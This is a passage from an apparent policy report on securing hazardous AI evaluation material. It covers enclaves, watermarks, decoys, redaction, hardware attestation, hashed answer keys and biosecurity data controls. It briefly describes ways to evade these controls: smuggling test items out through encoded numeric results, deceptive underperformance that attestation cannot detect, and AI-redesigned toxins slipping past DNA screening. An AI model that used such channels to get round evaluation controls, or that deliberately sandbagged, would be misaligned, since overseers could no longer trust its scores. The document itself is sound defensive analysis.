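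It is hard to know whether the reading rooms have prevented an attack. When the agencies wrote the rule, they acknowledged that they lacked the data to estimate how many lives would be saved or lost under different approaches. But the rooms have operated on these terms for about 25 years, so view-only access with a limit is practical to run.

### Limiting how much one person reads

A limit on how many items each person can read would still be useful for hazardous knowledge, but it should not reset each month. At 10 items a month, one person could read all of a 300-item test in 30 months, and she could remember the earlier items as she read new ones. The evaluator should set a lifetime limit for each reader and test, and count items she has read in earlier versions toward it.

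Suppose 3 of the 300 items could each give a capable reader the help she was missing. If she opened 10 items at random, she would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the three; if she opened 60, the chance would be 49%. A lower limit therefore reduces what any one reader is likely to learn, but not the total number of exposures if the evaluator brings in more readers to cover the rest.

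The item log would show if someone exceeded her limit under her own name, but not if two colleagues told each other about the items they had read. Similarly, the reading rooms could not stop a group of visitors from pooling their notes.

### Watermarks and decoys

A watermark identifies the reader on the page, for example by printing her name faintly across the screen. If she photographs a patient record or a test item and the picture appears online, the data owner can trace it to her. Retyping the text removes a visible watermark, and paraphrasing it also defeats subtler watermarks that vary the wording or spacing for each reader.

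A decoy record is an invented person or firm that appears in only one user's copy of the data. Nobody outside should know about it, so its appearance elsewhere suggests that user leaked it. An evaluator could likewise add different decoy items to each reader's copy of a test. If 3 of a reader's 300 items are decoys and she leaks one item at random, the chance that it is a decoy is 1%. The chance of leaking at least one decoy rises to about 42% if she leaks 50 items, and to 100% if she leaks them all. Like most of the other workplace controls, decoys mainly catch bulk copying.

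A decoy could also contain a plausible but false answer. Unlike a watermark, a false answer can survive in memory and in a paraphrase, so it might expose a reader who leaked the material without copying it. But a good checker looks for wrong answers, so she would probably report the decoy as a mistake. Once she recognised it, she would also know to leave it out of anything she leaked. The evaluator would have to remove these reports from the checker's findings before publication, or the test would look worse than it is.

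A reader who finds only one of three planted errors has probably missed real ones too. The planted errors should be harmless if someone acts on them, since a false laboratory instruction can injure people.

### Closing accounts and deleting files

When a project in the Turing Institute's enclave ends, staff remove the users' access, securely delete the data and dismantle the computers created for it. If the data are private records, this leaves very little that anyone could misuse.

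For hazardous knowledge, closing an account only prevents further reading, but it is still worth doing. A reader who can return to an answer has more chances to memorise it, and her circumstances may change after the evaluator has vetted her. In a privacy enclave, access often lasts for the whole project because the researcher keeps running new analyses. A checker reading 60 answers may need only a few days, and the evaluator should close her account as soon as she finishes.

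Deleting the working files leaves less for a hacker to steal later. But if the developer disputes the checker's findings, somebody will need to see exactly what she saw. The evaluator should therefore keep one well-protected master copy with the checker's notes and delete the rest.

A login after the closing date would show that access had not expired, and a search of backups might find files that should have been deleted. The Turing Institute acknowledges that it removes users on request rather than regularly checking whether each account is still needed. An evaluator with a small group of readers can easily check every account once a week.

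### Removing names and details

Data controls change the records themselves. The simplest control replaces each name with a code, or pseudonym. Arenas and colleagues point out that such records remain personal data, because anyone with the key can turn the codes back into names. Pseudonyms still help in a privacy enclave, because a user who opens a file at random will not immediately see whose it is. If the pseudonyms fail, someone recognises a person in the supposedly anonymous data.

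An answer key usually contains no personal names to remove. The evaluator could replace a pathogen's name with a code, but a specialist might recognise the pathogen from the rest of the answer, and a general laboratory technique would still be usable without the name. Pseudonyms could protect item writers from harassment or bribery, but the items would be just as dangerous.

Coarsening makes records less precise so that more people fit each description. For example, a file may give a person's age as 40 to 49 instead of 43, and a region instead of a postcode. The closest equivalent for hazardous knowledge is redaction, which removes or blurs the parts a reader could use. Replacing an exact quantity with "a small amount" hides a detail that may be hard to work out but leaves the general idea visible, so the evaluator may have to remove whole sentences.

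The chemical-accident rule shows how redacted information can still be useful. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the parts of each scenario that the EPA may put online, including the wind speed, the duration of the worst-case release and the safety systems that the company considered. The list leaves out the distance the chemical would travel and the number of people in its path. So outsiders can examine many of the company's assumptions without seeing the figures that the agencies thought would most help an attacker. People can also use an EPA online service to check whether a particular address might be in danger, without seeing the scenario.

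Redacting a test works when the checker does not need the redacted part. With most of the technical detail removed, she can still tell whether the grading instructions are consistent or whether a reply was a refusal, but she has to see an answer to judge whether it is correct.

Redaction can also bias her findings. Suppose the evaluator lets her read 240 of 300 items in full, and she finds mistakes in 12 of them, or 5%. The 60 redacted items are the hardest and most hazardous, and another 12 of those, or 20%, have wrong answers. The true error rate is then 24 in 300, or 8%. Her estimate is too low even if she checked every item correctly, because the evaluator did not choose the redacted items at random. Her report should state how many items she could not read in full and limit its conclusion to the ones she could.

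A redaction has failed if a specialist can reconstruct the missing text. The evaluator can test for this by giving the redacted item to someone who already knows the answer and asking how much of it she could have inferred. Knowing the answer makes it seem easier to infer, so the test will tend to overstate the danger, which is safer than understating it.

### Harmless substitutes

Synthetic data are records that a computer generates to resemble real ones. Researchers can use them to practise an analysis before they see the confidential file. But Arenas and colleagues warn that, depending on the method, synthetic records derived from real people's data may still count as personal data.

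In hazardous evaluations, an evaluator can use a proxy task, which replaces a dangerous assignment with a harmless one of the same kind, such as a procedure on a harmless organism that requires similar planning. Outside checkers can then read the whole task, the expected answer and the model's reply. They can judge whether the instructions are clear and the graders competent, and they can publish examples.

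The main difficulty is that a proxy becomes less safe as it becomes more realistic. If the dangerous part of the real task is the choice of pathogen, the evaluator can change the pathogen and keep nearly everything else. But if the dangerous part is a technique, readers can learn it from a proxy that uses it. A proxy with a different technique is safe to read, but it may not measure the ability people are worried about.

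Proxies also fail to test a model's safeguards, because a model may refuse the real request but help with the harmless one. A proxy about common bacteria could also make a model trained without viral data look more capable than it would be on the original task.

The evaluator can measure part of this problem by running several models on both the real tasks and the proxies. If five models score between 20% and 60% on the real tasks, and each model's proxy score is within a few percentage points of its real score, the proxies are probably a fair substitute for those models. If a sixth model scores 60% on the proxies and 35% on the real tasks, somebody has to find out why. The cause could be refusals, missing training data or a badly matched set of tasks, and outsiders who have seen only the proxies could not tell which.

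The comparison also depends on the evaluator reporting the real scores honestly. A few approved specialists should read some pairs of real and proxy tasks and confirm that they match. Proxies reduce the amount of hazardous material people have to read, but these specialists still need to read a small sample.

### A result that passes every statistical test

An enclave's last control is the review of results before they leave. SecureLab's minimum cell counts and its limit on dominant units are supposed to keep a table from describing one person or firm.

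Suppose the evaluator's confidential notes record the experience of 300 laboratories, half of which tried Method A and half Method B for the same dangerous purpose. A checker wants to publish this table:

| | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30 | 120 |
| Method B | 120 | 30 |

Every cell counts at least 30 laboratories, so the table passes even the stricter rule for tax data. Each laboratory counts once, so none accounts for more than about 3% of any cell, well under the 43.75% limit. The table does not reveal which laboratories took part. Adding a little random noise, as differential privacy requires, would not hide that one method works 80% of the time and the other 20%.

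The checker could also replace the table with the sentence "Method B works and Method A usually does not." It has no cells to count and identifies no individual. SecureLab's staff read the whole paper, so one of them might be alarmed by the sentence, but their statistical rules would give them no reason to stop it.

The same rules would block useful, harmless results. If a checker found 3 wrong answers among 300, a minimum count of 10 would prevent her from publishing the number. That number may be the reason for her visit, and an attacker would learn nothing from it as long as she did not describe the three answers. Minimum counts are the wrong test for hazardous knowledge, though they could still be useful if the notes contained records about people.

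Statistical rules have gaps even for private data. In 2019 Arenas and colleagues knew of no guidelines for checking the results of more complex machine-learning methods. They also noted that an analysis can produce information more sensitive than any of its inputs, such as a list of people who may have an undiagnosed illness, compiled from public social media posts. Similarly, a checker who summarised 50 fairly harmless answers in one clear paragraph could produce something more sensitive than any of the answers.

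### Review by a subject specialist

A specialist has to judge what readers would learn, instead of applying the statistical rules. The checker could begin by marking every sentence in her draft that depends on restricted material. A computer would then compare the entire draft with the test items to catch copied wording, including any she forgot to mark.

Next, a specialist reads the draft and completes the sentence the evaluator used to sort the items, stating what a capable reader could now do that they could not do before. She would have nothing to write for "3 of the 300 answers are wrong", but for the sentence about Method B she would write that the reader could now choose the right method without trying both. She also has to consider whether the draft reveals more when combined with earlier publications about the same test, so the evaluator needs to keep everything it has released in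 one place.

The specialist should already have read the relevant items, because she will then recognise a paraphrase more easily and her review will not expose anyone new to them. If she wrote the items, she may be tempted to remove criticism of them, so she should decide only whether a passage is hazardous and let others judge its accuracy.

When she objects to a passage, she should propose wording that keeps the finding. For example, she could replace "The answer key recommends the less reliable of two methods in item 212" with "One answer in the key is wrong, and the error would change the model's score by a third of a percentage point." Readers would lose the explanation but still learn that the key has a mistake and how much it affects the score.

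Results can leave the Alan Turing Institute's enclave only when the project manager, the data's owner and an independent-minded referee acting for the institute agree. Requiring the owner's consent makes sense for patient records, but in a safety evaluation it would let a developer block a finding it disliked. The developer should be able to object to a passage as hazardous, and a specialist from outside the company should rule on the objection by a fixed deadline.

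This kind of review is slower and less consistent than checking cell counts. Its worst failure would be publishing a sentence that helps someone cause harm. The evaluator might not find out until another specialist noticed it, when it would be too late to withdraw the knowledge. Excessive caution is easier to detect because a second specialist can read the passages that the first one removed.

The evaluator can estimate the reviewers' error rate in advance by testing them on invented drafts about harmless subjects. The reviewers would have to find the drafts that give away a supposedly secret technique, openly or through hints. A reviewer who caught 18 of 20 such drafts would score 90%, but with so few drafts her true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The exercise would be more useful for finding the kinds of hints that reviewers miss.

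### Verdicts on the controls

In the table, "kept" means a control can work much as it does in a privacy enclave, "changed" means it needs a different design, and "empty" means it does not reduce the danger from hazardous knowledge.

| Control | Verdict | What it can still do | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on download, copying and printing | Kept | Prevent bulk and word-for-word copies | Exact text appears outside, or a dummy file gets out |
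| Ban on phones | Kept | Prevents photographs | A photograph appears, or a test phone gets in |
| Ban on notes | Changed: notes stay inside | Keeps written details from leaving | Notes are missing or turn up outside |
| No internet | Kept | Prevents uploads and careless use of chatbots | Unexpected traffic in the firewall's logs |
| Supervised room | Kept | Enforces the bans and prevents borrowed logins | An attendant or a planned test finds a breach |
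| Session logs | Changed: one entry per item, with no routine video | Count exposures and narrow an investigation | The log differs from a prearranged reading order |
| Reading limit | Changed: lifetime instead of monthly | Reduces what one person can learn | The item log exceeds the limit; pooling stays hidden |
| Watermarks | Kept | Trace photographs and exact copies | A leaked copy has no readable mark |
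| Decoys | Changed: invented items or false answers | Trace large leaks and occasionally remembered ones | A known leak contains no decoy |
| Account expiry | Changed: days instead of the whole project | Ends further reading | A login after the closing date |
| Destruction of files | Kept, except for a master copy | Leaves less for a thief to steal | A forgotten copy turns up |
| Pseudonyms | Empty | Nothing against a reader who learns a technique | A reader can use the item with every name removed |
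| Coarsening | Changed: redaction | Hides usable details where the check does not need them | A specialist can reconstruct the missing text |
| Synthetic data | Changed: proxy tasks | Let people examine the method on harmless material | Scores on real and proxy tasks diverge |
| Minimum counts and dominance limits | Empty | Nothing against a general finding | A table like the one above passes |
| Output checking | Changed: review by a subject specialist | Keeps hazardous statements out of publications | Reviewers miss planted disclosures, or a specialist spots one in print |

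## Running code on material that outsiders never read

Workplace controls mostly limit what a reader can do with an item after she opens it. Some data enclaves don't let researchers open the records. Instead, a researcher sends in a program, the enclave runs it on the data, and she receives only results that staff have checked. An outside checker who can work this way never reads a hazardous item, so she adds no exposures.

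Running code on material that outsiders never read suits any question that a computer can answer by counting or comparing. The available designs differ mainly in how much the checker has to accept without verifying.

### Sending code to the data

OpenSAFELY, the platform for research on English primary care records, gives researchers dummy data, which describe invented patients in the same format as the real records. A researcher writes her analysis on her own computer and tests it on the dummy data until it runs without errors. She then submits the code, and the platform runs it on the servers that hold the real records. A public log shows which code ran and when, and staff check her tables and charts before releasing them. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access* describes safe settings in terms of technical controls on access. Remote execution is a strict control because researchers cannot browse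 the records.

An evaluator could publish 300 invented questions about cooking in the same file format as the real test, with columns for the question, the options, the correct letter, the model's reply and the grade. A checker would develop her programs on this dummy test, then submit them to run on the real one.

Her programs could recalculate the score, count refusals or measure how often two graders agreed. They could also find some flaws in the test without her reading a question. For example, if C is the correct option for 120 of 300 four-option questions, a model that always chooses C scores 40%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

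The same method works on a developer's files. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of collaboration, have shown how outsiders can query a private AI training dataset without access to it. A checker could use a similar query to count how many test questions appear in the training data. Any matches would be direct evidence of contamination.

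A program can show that two graders agreed on 95% of replies, but not whether either understood the science or whether a question measures anything important. Debugging is also harder, because a program that works on dummy data may fail on a real reply in an unexpected format, and the checker can't read the reply to find out why.

Remote execution protects the items only if the results are small. A dishonest checker could hide an item's text in the results, for instance by writing each letter as two digits. A 15-digit "average" could then hold seven letters, and about 130 such numbers could hold a 150-word item. If the evaluator rounds every result to a whole percentage, each can hold only one letter, and the same item would take about 900 results. The evaluator should therefore round the results, limit their number and have someone read the code before it runs.

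The checker still has to trust the evaluator who hosts the test. An evaluator who wanted a better score could run the checker's program on an edited copy of the test, and the result would look normal.

### Hardware enclaves that sign what they ran

A hardware enclave can reduce this need for trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that a dishonest host could look at the data on its computers, or could run a different program and report false results. The enclave guards against both in several steps:

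1. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to create a private key for signing. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The host's administrators can see only scrambled data.
3. The system calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one character gives a completely different one.
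4. The chip signs the hashes. This signed statement is an attestation.
5. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and sends its encrypted data only if they match.

In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. With an enclave, they can agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances. They learn only who is richer. In an AI evaluation, the two inputs are the developer's model and the evaluator's questions.

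The millionaires can read the whole program, but a developer may also want to hide some of the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party redact parts of its code, provided the software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. For example, hidden code could add two lists of numbers but could not open a network connection.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public record. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test's code and dataset. The auditor loads these into an enclave, the developer loads the model, and the enclave runs the test. It then publishes the score in a public log, with signed hashes of the model, the code and the dataset. Anyone who later uses a model in another enclave can check that its hash matches the tested model's, so a developer could not submit a cautious model for testing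 and sell a different one.

An attestation lets a checker confirm that a particular model, code version and dataset produced a particular score. If the answer key is wrong for item 212, the enclave will still calculate a wrong score and sign it. The dataset's hash can show that nobody changed the questions between two runs, but not whether the questions are good. The signature also can't show whether the model deliberately did badly.

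Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have broken several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on different manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. They note that this makes secrets less safe, because a single broken enclave can leak them. If attackers had a 1% chance of breaking each kind, using three would raise the chance of a leak to about 3%. That risk may be acceptable for a test of school arithmetic, but for hazardous items one well-chosen enclave is better.

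### What the prototypes cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. Their enclave had little memory and could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs these models, so they had to compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely.

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full-precision model on an ordinary GPU |
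|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, but their prices show that this compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from not using a GPU. The researchers expect GPUs with enclave support to bring the total down to perhaps five times the normal cost.

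Time would be a bigger problem than money. Ten runs of a 322-item test, with replies of 500 tokens each, would produce 1.61 million tokens. Generating them in the enclave would take ten days and cost about $93 at the prices in the table, compared with just over two hours and about $2 on the GPU.

The compressed model's lower accuracy also matters for tests of dangerous abilities, because the full model might pass a test of weapons knowledge that the compressed one failed. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable.

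Human work can take longer than the computing even when a GPU is available. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of a GPU enclave by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The three organizations used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for the secret material. With everyone on the same call, writing and approving the evaluation, running it and delivering the result took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, and a serious evaluation with lawyers and longer code would presumably take far more of their time.

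### A pilot with a commercial model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model in this class. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which develops benchmarks. Trask and colleagues, in their account of the pilot, report that no model had ever processed these prompts. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, along with cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in the local context.

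OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies, and that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The main aim was to prevent contamination, but in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to become particularly important for very sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity.

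AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies, so people still read whatever the model had produced about weapons. The enclave only kept Google's employees from reading the replies too, which has some value. Suppose five graders have to read the replies and ten of the developer's employees could otherwise open them. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something dangerous, excluding the ten employees lowers the chance of at least one leak from 1.5% to 0.5%.

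An AI grader inside the enclave could replace many of the remaining readers, but specialists would have to compare its grades with their own on a sample of replies. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a developer that receives a surprisingly bad score cannot check whether the questions were unfair.

The pilot fell short of its design in some respects. Gemini's software included proprietary components that the team judged too difficult to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all the code. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to place some trust in Google, the company it wanted to keep from seeing the prompts. Trask and colleagues disclose these shortcomings and plan to improve on them. They report no scores, and their figure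 for the extra computing, less than 5%, comes from Nvidia, which makes the GPU.

Governments are interested in the approach. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExecutiveGov dates the agreement to March 2026.

### Answer keys stored as hashes

An evaluator can also let anyone run a test without giving them the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) adapts a method that websites use for passwords. A website can store a hash of each password instead of the password. When a user logs in, the site hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the stored hashes has no practical way to recover the passwords except by guessing.

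For a hashed test, each expert writes questions and hashes the answers. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer those they feel sure about and hash their answers in the same way, so nobody has to send the auditor readable answers. The auditor then drops any question that has too few answers or mismatched hashes, and publishes the rest with the hashed answers. A developer can hash a model's reply to each question and check whether it matches the published hash.

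The experts hash each answer together with its question. Otherwise, an attacker could hash a long list of likely answers once and compare the results with the hashed answer to every question in the test.

Anyone can recalculate a score from a published test of this kind without special hardware. But every answer has to match exactly. A model that replied "acetylsalicylic acid" would get no credit if the key had "aspirin", so the question has to specify which kind of name to give. The test cannot score open answers, such as a plan or an explanation. A checker also cannot see whether the hidden answer is right. Agreement among experts who answered separately is good evidence, but they may share a mistake, and keeping only the questions they agree on removes the disputed ones that a critic might most want to examine.

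The main weakness is that attackers can guess the answers. They can solve a yes-or-no question by hashing "yes" and "no", and a question with four options takes at most four attempts. Bricman therefore wants obscure answers and a slow hash. With the settings he suggests, one core of an ordinary processor can try about one guess per minute.

At that speed, an honest tester who checks ten replies to each of 300 questions needs 50 hours on one core, or half an hour on 100. An attacker with a list of 10,000 possible answers to one question would need about a week on one core, or less than two hours on 100. An AI model can shorten the search by ranking the list. If the right answer is among its first 100 suggestions, the attacker will find it within 100 minutes on one core.

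The protection therefore weakens as models improve, even if they remain unreliable. A novice with a model that was right 61% of the time could use a published hash to check any of its answers in a minute. Bricman concedes that this confirmation would have some value to people with bad intentions, but argues that the aim is to make the search demanding enough to be unattractive.

Hashing also leaves the questions public, so anyone can see what specialists thought worth testing. It suits tests with harmless questions and long, exact answers that are hard to guess. If a biology test includes hazardous questions, an evaluator would do better to keep those questions and their answers in an enclave.

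### Biological data that models learn from

In biosecurity, the case for data enclaves is stronger when the hazardous material is AI training data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what a model could learn from the data, with each level adding stricter controls.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
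|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing in the levels below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on how much a user can take at once |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive or escape detection | Accredited users with hardware keys |
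| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a data enclave |
| BDL-4 | What could make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their known natural forms | Pre-screening, in a data enclave |

Early experiments suggest that withholding data limits what biological AI models can do. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training, and the models did poorly on tasks about those viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting the sequences of others it had not seen. Someone with the right data can therefore undo the precaution, which is a reason to control the data as well as the model.

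Bloomfield and colleagues say data enclave practices "map cleanly" onto the governance of biological training data. They point to OpenSAFELY and similar platforms as proof that enclaves work at scale, though they add that none has handled large AI training runs.

The comparison is more convincing for training data than for an answer key because training data are valuable mostly for their quantity. A model may find a pattern in a million laboratory measurements that no person would notice by reading them, but it would learn almost nothing from the five that a researcher happened to remember. The main threat is therefore that someone copies the file, as with the sociologist's household survey, and an enclave is designed to prevent that.

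The argument is weakest for BDL-4, because some of that data may link a particular change in a virus to a particular effect, and a specialist could remember a single striking line. Remote execution would be safer for such data than a desktop that displays the records. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest storing summaries calculated from the sequences, instead of the raw sequences, where the research allows it.

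### What a trained model carries out

Training a model in an enclave creates a new way for knowledge to leave it. The model learns from far more of the data than a person could, and its weights are a file that someone can copy perfectly. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 14 gigabytes. Output checkers can compare a table with a list of rules, but they cannot read 14 gigabytes of numbers and work out what the model has learned.

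Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar the export of raw weights for models trained on high-hazard data. They also want measures to stop anyone from extracting a model's training data. Differentially private training is one such measure, but the model would still learn any dangerous pattern that appears across thousands of records, like the finding about smoking.

Researchers could still use the model inside the enclave, with staff checking what they take out. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest screening results for dangerous sequences, usable protocols and advice on improving a pathogen. Screening would work well for a study that needs only an average or an accuracy score. It would be harder for a vaccine researcher who needs to know which changes in a virus might defeat her vaccine, because the result she needs could itself be hazardous.

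Bloomfield and colleagues also have doubts about hardware enclaves. They accept that enclaves can hide raw data from unauthorised people, including system administrators, but say that using them to mask sensitive data durably during research is an unsolved problem that "may be very difficult or impossible". Research is less predictable than running a fixed test. A scientist who gets a strange result may need to look at the records behind it, and each look reveals some of the hidden data.

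### Broad and narrow restrictions

The US National Academies objected in 2025 to broad restrictions on biological data. Such restrictions would mainly burden legitimate scientists, who use the same data to study diseases and develop treatments. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that open data speed up discovery and make research easier to repeat, and that governments should be wary of limiting access. They therefore propose restricting very little. Most data would stay at BDL-0, the rules would cover only newly created data, and governments would lift restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak.

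They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Existing controls on human genetic data show why scientists might insist on deadlines and appeals. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider a request, and researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Small laboratories would need public money, because a secure enclave with enough computing power to train AI models is expensive. The plan would eventually need other countries to adopt similar rules, because people can get a dataset from any country that allows its publication.

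Whether the restrictions can stay narrow depends on how models learn. The BDL scheme assumes that the most worrying abilities require functional data, which measure what a virus does. These data are much scarcer than sequence data, which record only the virus's genetic code and mostly belong in lower levels. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses replicate and survive from sequences alone. If larger models can learn the dangerous patterns that way, protecting only the top levels will achieve little, and extending strict controls to sequences would raise the National Academies' objection again. Bloomfield and colleagues propose testing this by training models with and without particular datasets and comparing what they can do.

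## Past attempts to share hazardous findings with selected readers

The Biosecurity Data Levels are still a proposal, but people have already tried to share hazardous knowledge with selected readers. In 2012, American officials looked for a way to share the details of two bird flu papers with health experts without publishing them. A non-profit in Geneva now handles requests for the hazardous parts of a Microsoft study, and US nuclear specialists have tested AI models inside the classification system.

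### Two bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it often kills those it does. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for US lawmakers. Nearly all the known cases came from close contact with infected poultry. In 2011 scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily between people.

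Two research groups with US government funding then produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his paper to the British journal *Nature*. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to the American journal *Science*.

The US biosecurity board, NSABB, reviewed both papers in late 2011. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members saw the general finding as important for public health because it showed that the virus could become a pandemic threat. But they feared the details would let others make a virus that spread between mammals. They advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the data needed to repeat the experiments, a step the board had never recommended before. They also urged the government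 to develop a secure way of sharing the missing details.

The journals did not have to follow this advice, because the Department of Health and Human Services, which the board advises, had no authority over them. The department had once failed to dissuade another journal from publishing a worrying paper. The editors agreed to consider redaction only if the full details could still reach the relevant flu researchers and the people around the world who monitor the virus, which would require an access scheme that did not yet exist.

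Officials had about four months before the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and asked what progress they had made. They replied that they had not yet identified a suitable mechanism but were still exploring the possibilities, as NSABB recounted that November.

### Obstacles to a secure mechanism

The scheme would have had to serve many readers in many countries. H5N1 had infected people in at least 15 countries, and the people who might have used the details to spot a dangerous strain included laboratory staff, vaccine researchers and health officials. A password-protected website could have delivered the files quickly, but someone would still have had to decide who qualified, check their identities and deal with rule-breakers under different legal systems.

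In February 2012, WHO convened a small group of flu and public health experts. They also considered publishing redacted papers and sending the removed details separately to legitimate recipients, but found that international agreements and national laws complicated this. They recommended publishing the papers in full, with a plan to explain the studies and their safety precautions to the public.

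The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework links countries' sharing of virus samples to a share in the benefits of research on them. The Congressional Research Service warned that some countries might see restricted results as a breach of this agreement and become less willing to send samples. Fewer samples could have made it harder to detect an emerging pandemic, even though the restrictions were meant to prevent one.

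American export law created another difficulty for future cases, because its exemption for fundamental research lapses if the government requires a national security review before publication. A laboratory in Wisconsin that accepted such a review as a condition of its grant might then need a licence to discuss its results with a foreign colleague in the next room. The restriction could cover ordinary conversation about the whole project, even if the review was meant to control only a few hazardous details.

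Federal policy offered few options between full publication and secrecy. Under a presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should normally be open, and any that could not be should be classified. Classifying the papers would have shut out most of the foreign health workers the journals wanted to reach.

*Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then decided not to consider removing key details from any future paper or sharing them only with selected recipients.

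### Why the board changed its advice

In March the board unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It voted 12 to 6 that the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper should be published after further scientific clarification. Without the rest of the record, a reader might conclude that the board gave in because officials could not build an access scheme.

But the researchers had revised the papers too, after presenting unpublished data at the WHO meeting, and one of them clarified that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also received a classified security briefing and heard new evidence about the virus in nature, which suggested that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance.

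Most members now thought the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, which would have been a reason to publish even if a secure mechanism had been ready. But they said Fouchier's paper should not include additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals.

The six dissenters read the same revised paper and concluded that it could be used immediately and directly to cause harm. They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in time, and watching for the published mutations might distract from others that mattered more. If they were right, restricting access would have done less damage than the majority feared, since few people could have used the details for good straight away.

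The missing mechanism may still have affected the vote. Without it, keeping the details from attackers also meant keeping them from health officials. The majority worried that this would damage international cooperation, and a working access scheme might have eased that worry. If three of the twelve members in the majority had preferred such a scheme to open publication, the vote on Fouchier's paper would have been tied. Nobody can tell whether they would have, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the board did not say how much weight it gave each factor.

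NSABB members disagreed about publication but agreed that a mechanism for sharing sensitive findings selectively was needed. In the document recommending publication, NSABB called it "essential" to have a feasible, secure way to give such findings to people with a legitimate need to know. The H5N1 dispute is therefore good evidence that officials could not design an international access scheme in four months during a public argument, but weak evidence that nobody could design one with more time.

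It also shows the problems with deciding late. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the experiments, did not realise how sensitive the results were until the authors submitted their papers. By then the journals, the authors, two governments' scientists and WHO all had an interest in the decision. Even the review spread the knowledge. If each of the 18 voting members read both papers, that made 36 exposures, not counting the editors and outside experts.

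A new federal policy in March 2012 moved the review to an earlier stage. The National Institutes of Health checked 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and identified 10 as particularly open to misuse. An access scheme for so few projects can be small, but it has to be ready before the results arrive.

### Tiered access to a study of DNA screening

*Science* took part in a more successful attempt 13 years later. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite a toxin so that the screening software no longer recognised it. The researchers worked only on computers, so they could not establish that the rewritten proteins would be toxic, but their data and code could have helped someone evade the screening.

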